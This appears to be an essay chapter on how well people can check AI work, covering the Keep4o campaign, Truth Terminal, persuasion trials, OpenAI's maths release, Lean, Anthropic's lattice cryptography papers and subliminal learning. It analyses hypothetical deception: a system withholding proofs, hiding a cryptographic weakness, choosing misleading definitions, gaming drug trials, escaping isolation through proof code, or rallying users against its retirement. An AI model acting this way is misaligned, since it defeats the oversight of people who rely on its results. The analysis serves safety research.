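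*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users who tried to build replacements for the model. Developers could still reach GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, the paid interface for building other products on its models. That access is ending too, on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

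The campaign, known as Keep4o, was still active in October 2026. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), reports that a supporter called BlueBeba asked OpenAI to make GPT-4o an open-weight model. The campaign had already won GPT-4o six more months in ChatGPT, but OpenAI could never withdraw the model after an open-weight release.

### Why users defended it

GPT-4o's users put pressure on OpenAI, the company that controlled it, which is something an isolated system cannot do for itself. The model may have sought their support. Their attachment may instead have been a side effect of OpenAI training the model to give answers people liked. Users may also have simply been defending a product that served their own purposes.

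Users' posts are good evidence that they had their own reasons for wanting to keep GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign. About 13 per cent showed practical dependence, for example on prompts and work routines that people had built around GPT-4o's behaviour. About 27 per cent showed emotional attachment, and 6.3 per cent showed both. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,400 posts by theme and found slightly more about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company (15.3 per cent) than about experiences with the model (14.9 per cent). Customers make similar complaints when a company discontinues other software they rely on.

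Training is a better explanation than practical dependence for posts about a dead friend. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. The company traced the problem partly to a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People do tend to choose flattery. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people talked to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one and one that challenged them, without knowing which was which. Asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 per cent chose the flattering one, mainly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them.

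Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024), in *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, describe this incentive mathematically. With a single user, the user's payoff is

u(a, ω) − c(τ)

where a is the action the user takes, ω is the true state of the world, τ is the transcript of the conversation and c is what the conversation costs the user. The AI's payoff is v(τ, ω), which does not depend on what the user does or how it turns out. Such an adviser has no incentive to change outcomes in the world, unlike a profit forecaster that is scored after people have read its forecast. But it does have an incentive to seem helpful while the conversation lasts. It might emphasise surprising facts over representative ones, for instance. Immorlica and colleagues give an example in which a rational user gains nothing from the adviser even though everything it tells them is true.

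There is much less evidence that GPT-4o sought support. Good evidence would include conversations in which it raised its own retirement without prompting, asked for help, or treated users differently if they could help. The two studies of the campaign analysed users' public posts, so they could easily have missed such behaviour, but the campaign can be explained without it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement, which could happen even if the model had no preference about being retired. The campaign more likely resulted from training that rewarded pleasing answers, combined with users' own interests.

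### Truth Terminal

The chatbot Truth Terminal looks more like a system that sought support, because its posts on the social network X included open requests for money. Andy Ayrey, a researcher and artist in New Zealand, created it in 2024 by training one of Meta's open-weight Llama models on text he chose, including his own conversations with chatbots and material about a joke religion based on an obscene internet meme.

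In July 2024, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen exchanged public messages with the bot about what it would do with money, then sent it an unconditional grant of $50,000 in bitcoin. In October, an anonymous person created a cryptocurrency token called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, named after the joke religion. Other users told the bot about it, and the bot's account endorsed it. Within weeks, the tokens had a total market value of hundreds of millions of dollars. Andreessen said he had no part in the token.

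People made every decision that moved money. Ayrey chose the training text, controlled the account and the wallet, and has said he reviewed posts before they appeared. Andreessen decided to make the grant. Somebody else created the token, and traders bought it, many presumably hoping to sell at a higher price. An isolated system could have had the same effect, because its words would also have reached the public through a person who approved them.

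The evidence here favours the explanation that people were pursuing their own ends. Ayrey's art and research project benefited from attention, and the traders could profit. The requests for money are weak evidence that the model had a goal, because a model trained on stories about a scheming chatbot will tend to write like that chatbot. Training on users' ratings explains little, since Ayrey used chosen texts instead, but his approval of posts could have had a similar effect. If someone approves the drafts most likely to attract attention, the account will seem skilled at attracting it even if the model writes at random.

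To separate the model's contribution from Ayrey's, an investigator would need the drafts he rejected as well as the posts he approved. If most drafts asked for money in ways suited to the reader, that would suggest the model was responsible, whereas if only a few did and Ayrey picked those, it would suggest he was.

### What a filter on single messages misses

For their trial, Luettgau and colleagues trained a second model on the judgements of clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors to check each of GPT-4o's messages for harmful advice. GPT-4o had to replace any message this filter flagged. A manual review found potentially harmful advice in only 0.09 per cent of all messages, and the filter kept those from participants. Three-quarters of the people then followed advice that had passed the filter. If this advice had leaned slightly towards leaving a job or ending a relationship,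 each message could still have been reasonable for the person who received it, and the filter would have had no harmful advice to flag.

Small shifts in one person's opinion could also add up. Suppose a weekly conversation moves someone's opinion by 1 point, and 80 per cent of any shift lasts from one week to the next. About 38 per cent of a single shift would then remain after a month, close to what the large persuasion trial found for GPT-4o. If the shifts simply add together, the total approaches 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 points. The persuasion trials did not test this, and the effect might level off once someone has heard all the arguments.

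Few trials follow people over several conversations, and many studies measure opinions only once, right after a single conversation. *Talk2AI* (2026) responded to this with a dataset of 770 people who discussed the same topic with a model over four weeks. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. With each session, participants felt closer to the chatbot and became more willing to take its advice, whether or not it knew anything about them. By the end, they were more comfortable asking it for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. But every group used a chatbot, so the study can't show how much would have changed without one.

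Ibrahim and colleagues included a group without a chatbot in a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Participants who talked to a flattering model ended up nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people who had a neutral model. The researchers could detect this small difference only because they had assigned people to models at random and compared the groups; nobody could have found it by reading the replies one at a time.

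A company that runs a chatbot could make similar comparisons between versions of its model. It could check whether advice on a subject leans the same way across thousands of users, or whether people consult others less after months of use. As with the hackable apps, a single case would reveal almost nothing, but the comparisons need few people if the effect is large. At the rates Salvi and colleagues found, about 22 shoppers in each group would give a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference between the openly persuasive chatbot and the search engine. For the chatbot that hid its intent, it would take about 100 in each group.

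Such measurements could also help distinguish between the explanations for GPT-4o's following. A model that sought support should appeal mostly to people who could help it, such as employees of the company or users with large audiences, while a model that training had made eager to please should flatter everyone about equally. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) takes a step in this direction by measuring how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from whether they work.

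Conversation logs rarely show whether a user took the advice, so the company would have to ask people later, as AISI did. Conversations about health and relationships are also private, and searching them for signs of influence creates its own risk. Outside researchers usually can't access the logs and would have to recruit volunteers.

Limiting the length and speed of a model's messages is a blunter filter that doesn't require judging their content. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues held a model to messages of about 50 words, sent at human speed, it lost its advantage and was only as persuasive as debaters who had received extra coaching. The limits cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. But they would also make a chatbot much less useful for many ordinary tasks, and a model as persuasive as a coached debater can still change opinions.

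### How far people resist

People do not always do what chatbots advise. About a quarter of the advice group in the AISI trial said they had not followed the advice, and 39 per cent of shoppers with the openly persuasive chatbot chose a book that was not sponsored. In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, people were initially less willing to take advice from a chatbot designed to personalise its answers, perhaps because they found it intrusive. Even strong persuasion had mostly worn off within a year. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues add that a persuasive model still has to reach people and hold their attention, which is harder outside a study that pays them. OpenAI also eventually retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT despite the campaign.

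This is a good argument against the idea that a chatbot could talk anyone into anything, but it is less reassuring about smaller influence over many people. The early resistance to personalised advice shrank over five days. Readers were also poor at spotting false claims. In the contest with human persuaders, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether people felt lied to (r = 0.05).

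Comparing sources would help, but people may do it less after a pleasant conversation. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who had discussed a problem with a flattering chatbot were more likely to feel they had already talked it through enough. Someone who does seek a second opinion may ask another chatbot, which could share the first one's mistakes, as the trading models did.

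An AI system can also gain influence without most people's support. The great majority of ChatGPT's users had stopped using GPT-4o by early 2026, but a small minority kept the campaign going for more than a year. Truth Terminal received $50,000 from a single donor.

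## Mathematics and cryptography from unreleased models

A complete mathematical proof contains everything a reader needs to confirm the result, whoever or whatever wrote it. This makes a proof easier to check than a chatbot's advice, which people usually have no way to check before following it. Proofs are therefore among the easier kinds of AI work to use without trusting the system that produced them.

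In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a large set of results from models they had not released. Outsiders could read the results but couldn't question the models or see most of their working. They were in much the same position as people who receive work from an isolated AI system, although an unreleased model is not necessarily isolated.

### 722 manuscripts in one release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to or progress on 372 open problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the 372 are about 9 per cent of the total. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts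 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases.

*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one AI agent. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

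A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Within four days, another 14 needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in advanced mathematics. OpenAI had warned readers that the papers were at different stages of verification, and wrote in its notes that some results without machine-checkable proofs "could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

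The withdrawals show how one mistake can spread through papers that depend on each other. Other manuscripts in the release are similarly linked. One proves that no algorithm can decide, for every equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, addition and multiplication, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the same release, so a mathematician who checked the whole proof would still need to check those two papers.

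### What Lean checks

None of the three withdrawn papers came with code for Lean, a programming language and proof assistant introduced in 2013. Lean addresses what Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally verify every result they use. A Lean proof involves four steps:

1. A person or an AI system writes the definitions and the statement of the theorem in Lean's language.
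2. The person or system then writes the proof, also as code. Lean has commands that fill in routine reasoning, and it expands the whole proof into elementary steps.
3. A small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules of logic.
4. If all the steps pass, the statement follows from the definitions and a few standard axioms.

The person using the result has to trust Lean's kernel, which checks the proof, but not the proof's author. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, notes in the slides *Lean* that users can also export proofs and check them independently. This is useful because Lean has had a soundness bug, the kind of error that could let it accept an invalid proof.

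An author can also leave gaps that a reader has to look for. The placeholder command "sorry" makes Lean accept a claim without proof, and everything built on that claim has the same gap. An author can also add new axioms or use a command that hands part of the checking to a much larger program. Noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* found none of these shortcuts in the main files for ten earlier results from OpenAI.

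A Lean proof is also a program, so checking it means running code that an AI system may have written. When Anthropic produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked the mathematician behind the blog Xena to look at it. He put the code in a sandbox first, because it could in theory have deleted his files (Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026). A proof from an isolated system would need the same caution, because checking it on an ordinary networked computer could let the system act outside its isolation.

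### Whether the statement matches the paper

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people have to judge whether that statement matches the paper's claim. Xena gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and a version that covers all of them is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

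People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the false version. A mistake that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous. Suppose the author writes that for any positive a, b and c, the equation fails for *some* exponent of 3 or more, instead of *every* one. This is true and takes only a few lines to prove, because the equation can't hold for both 3 and 4. Lean would accept the proof, and a careless reader might think it had confirmed Fermat's Last Theorem.

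The effort needed to check a formal statement varies widely. One of OpenAI's results shows that the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement takes nine lines and uses a standard definition of the function, which leaves little room for a trick. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, is much harder to check. The company Axiom proved the theorem in Lean using an AI-generated library, and a reader would need to check about 5,600 lines of definitions in that library. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully.

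He thinks the best evidence that those definitions are right is that Axiom proved the theorem. This is reasonable evidence against honest mistakes, because a wrong definition would probably make such a precise classification false. The evidence is much weaker if the system that wrote the definitions was also trying to mislead people, since it could choose definitions that made an easier statement true.

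About 45 per cent of OpenAI's papers came with some Lean code, but the code doesn't always cover the main result. Xena counts 290 theorems with code, and in about 38 of those cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem. But Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that OpenAI counted 300 main results as formalized, which is hard to reconcile with the roughly 250 left in Xena's count after excluding those cases.

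A formal proof can also settle a paper's main question without covering all its claims. In December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers about spaces that have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted the proof for one such space, which is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. OpenAI also claims in the papers that there are infinitely many.

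### Problems that produced no paper

A proof checker can examine only the proofs a system submits. OpenAI's model produced nothing publishable on more than 3,600 of the problems it received. Most were presumably too hard for it, but an outside observer couldn't tell if the model had found a proof and withheld it. A system with an aim of its own could influence research by solving only the problems that served that aim, and every proof it published would still pass Lean. There is no evidence that OpenAI's model did this.

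Seeing how the model reached a result could help investigators look for such behaviour, but OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) complained that readers knew almost nothing about the procedure. Readers can work out a rough failure rate from the number of problems attempted, but they can't tell why the attempts failed.

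People also have to decide what credit and importance a result deserves, and Lean cannot judge whether an author has treated earlier work fairly. The ten earlier results, from August 2026, all had Lean proofs but still led to a dispute over academic standards. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) covers the dispute.

Lean also can't determine what a theorem is useful for. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) he expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find practical uses for some of them. If so, these proofs would have influence mainly through what people learned and built afterwards, which Lean would not have checked.

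### An attack too expensive to run

Anthropic's results from the following month had a more immediate effect on people's plans. On 30 November 2026, the company published four papers on lattice cryptography, which is meant to protect data from quantum computers. An internal research version of Claude found the results. *Anthropic's Claude Found a Theoretical Crack in Post-Quantum Encryption* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI models also wrote Lean proofs of the 132 main theorems.

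The problem at the centre of the papers is called learning with errors. In simplified form, an attacker sees a table of numbers A and a list of results b, where

b = As + e

and has to find the secret s. The term e stands for small random errors. Without them, school algebra would be enough to find s, but with them the problem becomes extremely hard at the sizes people use. The US standards agency, NIST, bases two of its standards on a version in which A follows a regular pattern. These are ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. The pattern makes the systems more efficient, but it also gives an attacker something to exploit.

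Claude found a way to exploit it with a quantum computer. The new algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, so the number of steps it takes grows much more slowly than exponentially as the key gets larger. It is faster than older attacks on large enough keys, but it can be far slower on keys of ordinary size. As an invented example, suppose the best old attack on a key of size n takes 2 to the power n/4 steps, and a new attack takes 2 to the power (log₂ n)³. For a key of size 1,024, the old attack takes 2²⁵⁶ steps and the new one 2¹⁰⁰⁰. For a key of size 16,384, the old attack takes 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps and the new one 2²⁷⁴⁴. All of these are far too many steps to carry out.

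The result worries cryptographers because larger keys, the usual defence against better attacks, add less protection against this kind of attack than people expected. In the example, doubling the key from 1,024 to 2,048 would double the exponent for the old attack, from 256 to 512, but would raise the exponent for the new attack by only a third, from 1,000 to 1,331.

Two weeks before publication, Anthropic shared the results with several members of a newly formed panel of 21 experts. The panel's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, 2026) concludes that, against the current standards, the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far beyond practical reach, and calls its scale "galactic". *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026),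 a guide from a security company, also says that the results do not break lattice cryptography.

### How a theorem changes security plans

The panel expects researchers to improve the attack soon, although nobody knows whether the improvements will make the systems people use easier to break. It still advises organisations to keep moving to post-quantum systems, because breaking the older ones would take a much smaller quantum computer. It also recommends that they choose the highest security level each application can support, and design systems so that they can replace one method quickly. The panel encourages hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics, and wants standards bodies to approve more varied designs, even if these are less efficient.

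All of this costs money, even though nobody can carry out the attack that prompted it. An organisation that has to keep medical records secret for thirty years can't wait to see whether the attack improves. Anthropic still considers ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest methods of their kind, but the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured (patterned) lattices, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026).

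The output that caused this was true, so a filter for false or faulty work would not have blocked it. Lean could confirm the theorems, but not the judgement that the attack would improve or that a hybrid was worth the expense. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) adds that formal correctness doesn't guarantee that each formal statement matches what the papers say, and points to a file called "departures" in Anthropic's repository.

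Anthropic also said it had found no better attack on unstructured lattices, which lack the regular pattern, and some of its theorems strengthen the case for them. The panel counts this as meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure. A proof checker can confirm the theorems, but not that the search for an attack was honest. A system that wanted people to adopt a certain method could publish a real weakness in a rival method and conceal one in the method it preferred. Nothing suggests that Claude did so. Human cryptographers can guard against the possibility by attacking both methods themselves, and a hybrid limits the damage if they miss something.

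### Weaknesses known only to a few

The same week, US officials called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, but the lattice papers were not the reason. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the government. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and, according to the companies, pose no immediate threat to the public.

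The public received neither the models nor the results. The secrecy gives defenders time, but outsiders can't run a proof checker or commission a review, so they have to rely on the companies and the government. Anthropic and OpenAI are acting on the findings and plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. They had expected this to take several years.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

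These cases bear on a dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano about whether humans can check an AI's work. Yudkowsky thinks humans can't check any output that could save the world, while Christiano thinks checking work is nearly always much easier than producing it. Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic, also thinks evaluating work is generally easier than doing it.

Lean lets people confirm a theorem without understanding its proof, which supports Christiano and Leike on one important point. Yudkowsky's thirteenth-century reader, by contrast, can't tell from a drawing why an air conditioner cools a room. A proof also covers every case its theorem describes, whereas the security tests used on AI-written code show only that particular attacks failed. People can therefore be confident in some results that no human could have found, provided they understand what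 the theorem states.

The October release also shows that a model can write papers faster than people can check them, even if each paper is easier to check than to write. If a specialist needed a week for each of the 722 manuscripts, reading them all would take about 15 working years. Four days after the release, according to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, the Xena post said that many of the necessary tests had still not been done, although its author had no reason to expect them to fail. Other AI systems could help compare the statements with the papers, but they might share the first system's blind spots.

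Neither case disproves Yudkowsky's claim, because no theorem about prime numbers or lattices is powerful enough to fall under it. His argument is also about consequences, which Lean doesn't check. In the lattice case, computers could check the theorems, but a panel of experts had to work out what the theorems meant for existing systems, and the panel did not settle the most important question. Yudkowsky's argument is strong as a warning about effects in the world but much less convincing as a general claim that people can't verify what they couldn't have produced.

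### Drugs and business plans

Most valuable work has no formal statement to prove. A developer might want a new drug to lower blood pressure without causing unacceptable harm, for example. No existing set of definitions describes the human body well enough for a computer to prove that a molecule will do this, so the developer has to test it on people.

A model might propose a drug molecule in an afternoon, but testing it in a trial takes years and thousands of volunteers. Even if none of 3,000 people has a particular severe reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000 at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, which would mean about 1,000 reactions among a million patients. Drugs are therefore a clear exception to the rule that checking work is easier than producing it, at least if producing a drug means only designing the molecule.

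In one respect, though, a trial is a better check than a proof, because it measures the effect people care about. Doctors can learn that a drug works without knowing why. But an AI system that knew how the trial worked could design a harmful drug that passed it. If the trial lasted two years, for example, the harm could appear after five. Regulators could reduce that risk by approving the drug for a small group first and following those patients for longer, but this would delay the benefit to everyone else.

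A business plan is harder still to check. Suppose an AI system advises a supermarket chain to merge with a competitor. Accountants can check the arithmetic and lawyers can check the contracts, but the merger happens only once. If profits rise over the next five years, nobody can rerun those years without the merger to see whether the advice was good. The chain could learn more from a plan it can test in stages. For example, it could try a new pricing system in twenty shops and compare their results with those of twenty similar shops.

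The owners also have to decide what to measure. If they judge the pricing system only by profit, the trial could succeed while staff lose the ability to set prices without the AI. A reviewer would notice this loss only if someone had asked whether the shops could still set prices on their own.

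## Training data produced by one model for another

Developers often train one AI model on text that another model wrote. Hardly anyone reads this text for its own sake, so it has its effect by changing the model trained on it, rather than by misleading a reader as a bad business plan can. Reading the text may not reveal what that effect will be.

The usual method is distillation, in which developers train a student model to imitate the outputs of a teacher model. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes it as a common way to build smaller or cheaper models. This gives training data commercial value. The owner of an isolated system could ask it for 100,000 worked maths problems, carry them out on a disk, and sell a smaller model trained on them. The smaller model need not be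 isolated, so if it picks up the teacher's dispositions along with its skills, those dispositions can affect events the teacher can't reach.

### A preference for owls

In a 2025 preprint, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a student model can pick up a trait from data unrelated to that trait. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published a later version of the study in April 2026.

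In the best-known experiment, researchers created a teacher model by instructing OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to love owls. They asked the teacher to continue lists of numbers and filtered out any answer that referred to the trait, however indirectly. They trained a student model, another copy of GPT-4.1 without the owl instruction, on the remaining lists. They then asked the student neutral questions, such as what its favourite animal was.

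Students trained this way named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 per cent of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). Students whose teacher had no favourite named the same animal or tree 12 per cent of the time. This second group served as a control, because training on any list of numbers might change a model's answers. The two groups differed only in whether their teacher had a favourite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers.

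Cloud and colleagues repeated the experiment with a misaligned teacher, a model inclined to give harmful answers, and removed numbers with negative associations from its lists. The student still became misaligned. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* reports that when the student was asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it proposed eliminating humanity to end suffering.

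The trait passed mainly between copies of the same model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), which shares some researchers with the original study, reports that the preference for owls did not transfer when GPT-4.1 wrote the numbers and the student was a Qwen model from Alibaba.

### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose a teacher and a student start as identical models, and the teacher then changes slightly. If the student takes one small enough training step towards imitating the teacher on any task, its internal settings can't move away from the teacher's, and they move closer if the teacher's change affects the outputs the student sees.

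The main step of the proof is short. A model's behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called weights. Let Δ be the small change to the teacher's weights that produced its trait. On an unrelated task, this alters the teacher's output by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how strongly each weight affects each part of the output. If training reduces the squared difference between the two models' outputs, the student's first step changes its own weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between the two changes is

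Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²

which can't be negative, because it is a positive number times a square.

A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how a trait can pass from teacher to student through unrelated data. Suppose the model's answers to number questions depend on a + b, while its liking for owls depends on a alone. The teacher's a rises by 0.1, so its number answers shift by 0.1. Training the student on only those answers raises both of its weights by 0.05, which matches the teacher's numbers exactly and also gives the student half of the teacher's extra liking for owls. In a student built differently, the weight behind owls might have no effect on numbers, so the student could learn to match the numbers without any change in its liking for owls.

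Real training takes thousands of steps, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem guarantees only the first. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) studies later steps in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher was trained to recognise digits. The student started with the same initial weights but was trained only to copy the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise.

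The student had never trained on a digit, yet it identified an average of 55 per cent of them correctly over 100 runs, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing. The overlap between copying the spare outputs and learning digits was tiny at each step, but it was positive about 78 per cent of the time. When Kitkana and Arora subtracted the overlapping part from every step, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, although the student still copied the spare outputs just as well.

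*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces most of the effect in language models to a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to a model's internal activity as it processes text. An instruction to love cats works much like adding a vector that makes the model favour cats and also slightly changes which numbers it picks when writing number lists. A student model that learns to reproduce those lists ends up with a similar vector, and so also favours cats. The effect on number choice is specific to each model. Adding a trait's vector to OLMo, an open model, made it worse at predicting the number lists that another model, Qwen, had written under the same trait.

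Accidental connections inside the model seem to carry much of the signal in the numbers. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether the numbers instead carry some faint meaning. For example, a model that loves cats might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. They added random noise to a model's weights before making both teacher and student from it. The noise should blur meaningful associations and so weaken the transfer, but it made the transfer 1.9 times stronger in a Gemma model and 1.3 times stronger in a Llama model.

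### How reliable the effect is

Van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced the animal experiment with open-weight models, since OpenAI no longer offers the training service the original study used. They also tested other traits. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher told to favour Donald Trump named Trump in about 78 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for the control student. Training on lists of chess moves also passed on preferences, though more weakly than training on numbers.

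The results varied by animal and by model. Qwen students trained on numbers from teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name those animals. The effect was smaller in Gemma than in Qwen and almost absent in Ministral.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most sceptical account. LoRA is a training method that saves computation by leaving a model's weights unchanged and training a small add-on to them. The researchers found that transfer was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the model's standing instructions. One student named wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers when the instructions matched those used in training, but only 12.9 per cent when the researchers removed them. Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an unstable way to pass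 on behaviour.

Blank and colleagues also found the effect only with this kind of add-on, called LoRA. That is a serious limit for the open-weight experiments, but it may not apply to the others. Kitkana and Arora's digit network had no add-on, although it was tiny and its student copied exact numerical outputs instead of text. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how its training service worked, so outsiders can't tell whether the GPT-4.1 results depended on LoRA.

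Failures to find the effect are also hard to interpret. Nief and colleagues saw no transfer in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe used different settings and got Llama 3.1 students to name the target animal almost every time. Ministral may be resistant, or the effect may appear only with settings that nobody has tried.

A disposition that would give an AI system leverage would probably be more complicated than a liking for owls, so Dubiński and colleagues tested whether skills could pass in the same way. They trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, then trained a student on its answers to general instructions, after removing anything about counting or spelling. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent. In the first version of the experiment, a control student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6 per cent. They also found that students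 partly acquired behaviour that appears only under certain conditions, and a tendency to cheat in a game.

The student models always did worse than their teachers, and some skills did not transfer through text alone. One teacher had learned to predict the outputs of an arbitrary mathematical function. Its student picked up part of this skill when trained on the probabilities the teacher gave to the 32 most likely next words at each point. A student trained only on the teacher's text learned the format of the answers but nothing useful about the function. The owner of an isolated system could therefore pass on less of the signal by selling its text without the probabilities.

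### What a filter for meaning misses

An output filter for training data usually looks for harmful or irrelevant content. A code scanner can find a dangerous line if its rule is right, but in subliminal learning the data may contain nothing for a filter to find. Hadley and Gultepe note that the original study gave the number lists to AI judges, which couldn't identify the trait. Putting the lists in a model's prompt, without training on them, didn't reveal it either.

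Checking that training data is correct doesn't remove the influence of the model that wrote it. Every solution in a maths dataset could pass a proof checker and still reflect that model's habits. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a politically biased model whose code or mathematical reasoning could pass its bias on to later models.

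The difficulty with statistical filters is training them to detect an unknown trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish number lists written by a teacher with a trait from lists written by a control model. Given one list of each kind, it would correctly identify which was which about 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. If that small advantage is real, combining the results from 10,000 lists might be enough to tell the two datasets apart. But the classifier needed labelled examples of both kinds, which a buyer who suspects an unknown trait doesn't have.

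A filter can also alter the data instead of selecting from it. Shuffling the numbers in each list or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal, according to Hadley and Gultepe. Shuffling does no harm to random numbers, but it would ruin a program or a proof. Paraphrasing suits essays better than code, and a different model should do it because the original teacher could reintroduce its own patterns.

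Filters can also miss harmful data whose meaning can be inspected. In an October 2026 stress test at Anthropic, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues found that training data could pass a screening system and still make a small model misaligned (*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*).

In the subliminal learning experiments, researchers gave the teacher model a trait, and its ordinary outputs passed the trait to the student model. None of the teachers was trying to influence its student. A system with harmful goals could therefore pass some of them on without planning to, and investigators who looked for signs of a plan would find none. Oskar Hollinsworth, a researcher at the safety organisation FAR.AI who reviewed the *Nature* paper, told Live Science that he thinks accidents are more likely than misuse at the largest AI companies.

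### Protecting the student

The simplest protection is to choose a student that doesn't share the teacher's starting model. This can be inconvenient because, as Kitkana and Arora note, distillation often works better when the student starts from weights derived from the teacher's, and because a company that builds each model from the last may have no unrelated one available. Models from the same family are too close to count as unrelated. Blank and colleagues found that steering vectors helped to predict number lists across two versions of OLMo, but not between OLMo and Qwen. A buyer needs a record of where both the data and the student came from to know whether the teacher and student are related.

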